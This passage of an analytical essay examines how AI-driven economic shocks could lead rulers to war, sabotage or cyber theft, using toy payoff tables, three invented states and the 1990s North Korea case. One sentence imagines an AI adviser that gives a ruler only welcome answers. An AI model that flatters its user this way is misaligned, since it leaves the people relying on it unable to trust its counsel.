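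AI could make accusations against foreigners more believable in another way. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Fearon warns that AI may let individuals and small groups run mass campaigns to undermine social cohesion. A frightened ruler could then mistake a home-grown protest for a foreign attack, or a cynical one could pretend it was one, and citizens and other governments could not easily check the claim.

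### Cheaper ways to attack

A ruler can now start a conflict without an invasion. Cyberattacks and sabotage cost little, and cheap drones have given small states and armed groups a reach that once required a large industry. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Mueller explains that such attacks are hard to deter because the threat of retaliation works only if the victim can find out who was responsible, and many cyberattacks, acts of sabotage and assassinations can be carried out without revealing that. The alternatives are to make attacks harder to carry out or to offer a potential attacker something better than attacking.

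A government has to deny a secret attack, so the attack can't produce a public victory, but it can bring in money. North Korean hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, according to the US government. Such theft meets a ruler's need to pay soldiers more directly than capturing a province would.

Smaller attacks can replace larger ones, but they can also start conflicts that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Suppose the ruler in the nuclear example can choose peace, a border raid, or sabotage and theft. Peace and the raid have the same odds as before, while sabotage and theft give a 15 per cent chance of keeping office and a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear war. K again measures how bad nuclear war would be for the ruler compared with losing office.

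| K | Peace | Sabotage | Raid | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | Raid, as before |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | Sabotage instead of a raid |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Sabotage instead of peace |

The most desperate ruler still sends soldiers. The most cautious one, who would have kept the peace, now takes a small risk.

AI could also lower the cost of open war, which is another of the six ways in the Bulletin article. If drones cut each side's cost from 0.05 to 0.02, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04. A leader's personal gain of 0.05 from fighting would then rule out every peaceful settlement, which it would not have done before. The war in Ukraine suggests that costs may instead rise, at least for an attacker, because drones have made massed tank assaults far more costly.

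### Three invented states

The six conditions set out at the start can now be applied to three very different governments, each facing a severe AI economic shock.

| Condition | Rich democracy | Party-run autocracy with strong AI firms | Personalist nuclear state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shock threatens the leader | Holds | Fails while AI profits last | Holds |
| Removal would be forcible or ruinous | Fails, unless the leader fears prison | Fails while the party can retire its leader | Holds |
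| Conflict improves the leader's odds | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful; the army has decayed |
| No cheaper remedy exists | Fails | Fails | Fails if outsiders pay |
| Nobody stops the leader | Fails | Fails while the party can overrule its leader | Holds, unless officers refuse |
| Catastrophe does not deter | Fails | Fails | Depends on the neighbour and on K |

In the rich democracy, unemployment has doubled and the prime minister will probably lose the next election. The prime minister can expect a pension and perhaps a comeback, and has little reason to risk either on a war. The government can also borrow, and parliament can refuse to support an attack. A leader might be more willing to risk war if they expected prison after losing office, or believed that the next government would use AI to entrench itself and make their defeat permanent.

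Checking the six conditions would not reveal the slower danger seen in Germany in the 1930s, when a slump helped bring to power a leader who later went to war from a secure position.

The autocracy has lost as many office jobs, but its AI companies' profits have grown and the state takes a large share. Graduates protest, and the party can afford both to watch them and to employ them. Its committee could vote out a failing leader or refuse to approve a war. If one person has taken over the committee, the second and fifth conditions may hold after all, but that person is still in little danger while money keeps coming in. The country also expects to be stronger next year, which gives it a good reason not to fight this year and gives its rivals a motive for preventive war or sabotage.

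A collapse in AI investment would change this. Within a few months, the same government would lose its revenue and its hope of overtaking its rivals. The party could still retire the leader, so the second condition might hold only if the leader had already removed that power. That combination would be much more dangerous than mass unemployment alone.

The personalist state earned its foreign currency from call centres and software, and has lost that work. The ruler expects a coup and needs nobody's permission to attack. But the third condition is weak, because years of purges have left an army that may be unable to win a war. The ruler could learn this from an AI adviser when no general dares to say it, or could get only welcome answers from it. Sending units of doubtful loyalty to the border, stealing money online or testing a missile may serve the ruler better than invading another country.

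Outsiders can change the fourth condition more easily than the others. North Korea lost its cheap Soviet oil and much of its trade after 1991, and a famine later in the decade killed hundreds of thousands of people. It had a nuclear programme but hadn't yet tested a weapon. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors, and the United States, South Korea and others later sent large amounts of food. North Korea landed commandos in the South from a submarine in 1996, but it didn't start a war, and Kim Jong Il stayed in power until he died in 2011.

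One case isn't enough to show that aid prevented a war. A ruler who receives aid for being dangerous also has a reason to stay dangerous. Donors may refuse the next request, especially if AI has hurt their own economies, and the invented ruler might then shell an island or fire a missile over a neighbour to get the donors' attention.
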